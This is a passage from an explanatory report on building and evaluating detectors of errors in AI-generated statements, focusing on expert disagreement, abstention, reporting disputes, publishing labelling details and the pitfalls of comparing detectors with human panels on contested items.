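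When a score of 0.6 means that experts are split, asking one more expert mostly adds another opinion. This is still useful if that expert has the authority to decide, such as the doctor responsible for the patient or the lawyer who will sign the advice. Otherwise, reporting the disagreement gives the user more information than a flag or one reviewer's verdict.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
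|---|---|---|
| Flag as an error | The statement is probably wrong, and evidence could show it | Presenting one side of a dispute as fact |
| Abstain | The statement is unlike anything in the training data | The user may mistake silence for approval |
| Report a dispute | Informed experts give different labels after seeing the same evidence | Making a plain mistake look like a respectable view |
| Refer to a person | A further check could settle the matter, or someone has authority to decide | Delay, expense and dependence on one person's habits |

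Developers can train a system to abstain, as Franzone and colleagues did for questions that the supplied documents could not answer. A detector should show when it has abstained, because a user who sees no warning may assume that the statement passed.

A useful report of a dispute includes the competing views and their reasons, not only the vote. In the example of the overruled rule, reporting only that "four of five lawyers say this is an error" would badly mislead a user. Adding that one lawyer cites a judgment from last month that overruled the rule would let the user check. For the insurance clause, the report could say that some lawyers read the pollution exclusion narrowly and others broadly. It could also note that the AI system stated one reading as settled law, which may be a mistake even if that reading is defensible.

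Developers also need to score a detector's reports that experts disagree, because otherwise a detector that reported disagreement about every statement would never be marked wrong. They can show new experts a sample of the statements reported as disputed, along with the evidence, and count how many the experts still disagree about.

### What to publish with a detector

A user can't interpret a detector's score without knowing what it estimates, who labelled the training data and how the developer combined their votes. For an insurance detector, the developer might write that the score estimates the share of New York insurance lawyers who would have called a statement an error on 1 June 2026. The developer should add that five lawyers labelled each training statement, that three of them mainly represent policyholders, that all five saw the full contract and worked separately, and that the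 detector was trained on soft labels. The developer should also give the threshold for flagging a statement and explain how it weighs missed errors against false alarms.

Results should cover more than one reference set, since GPT-5's precision in Cecil and Freedman's data was 2% or 90% depending on the labels. They should also separate settled from contested items. These invented results for 1,000 statements show why:

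| Comparison | 800 settled | 200 contested | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with the training panel's majority | 95% | 80% | 92% |
| Detector with another panel's majority | 95% | 45% | 85% |
| One training-panel lawyer with the majority of the others | 96% | 65% | 90% |

In the top row, the detector agrees closely with its training panel. On contested statements, it agrees with that panel more often than one of the panel's own lawyers does. But it agrees with another panel on only 45% of those statements, which suggests that it learned the training panel's idiosyncrasies. The developer should also report how often the two panels agree with each other.

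The share of contested items strongly affects an overall average. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* sorted items from three software-engineering data sets by how much people's ratings differed, and the group with the least agreement made up between 3% and 50% of the items, depending on the data set and question. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items. An AI judge's score for matching the most common label, on a two-way scale, was 0.80 where three or four annotators agreed and 0.755 where only two did. Part of this drop may come from the label rather than the judge, since a label chosen by only two of five people could easily change with another panel.

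Comparing a detector with human experts on contested items can also be misleading. If a developer selects the statements on which lawyers A and B disagree, A and B never agree on them. A third lawyer has to side with one or the other, so their rates of agreement with A and with B average 50%. The third lawyer looks better than A and B without being more skilled, and so would a detector. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* put a person in the AI judge's place and found that this effect reproduced GPT-4-turbo's apparent advantage over people in judging the content of contested code summaries.

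The remedy is to have one group of experts sort the items and another provide the labels and the human baseline. With six raters per item, three can do each job, and the developer can average the results over all 20 ways of dividing the raters. Users can repeat this check only if the developer publishes each expert's votes.
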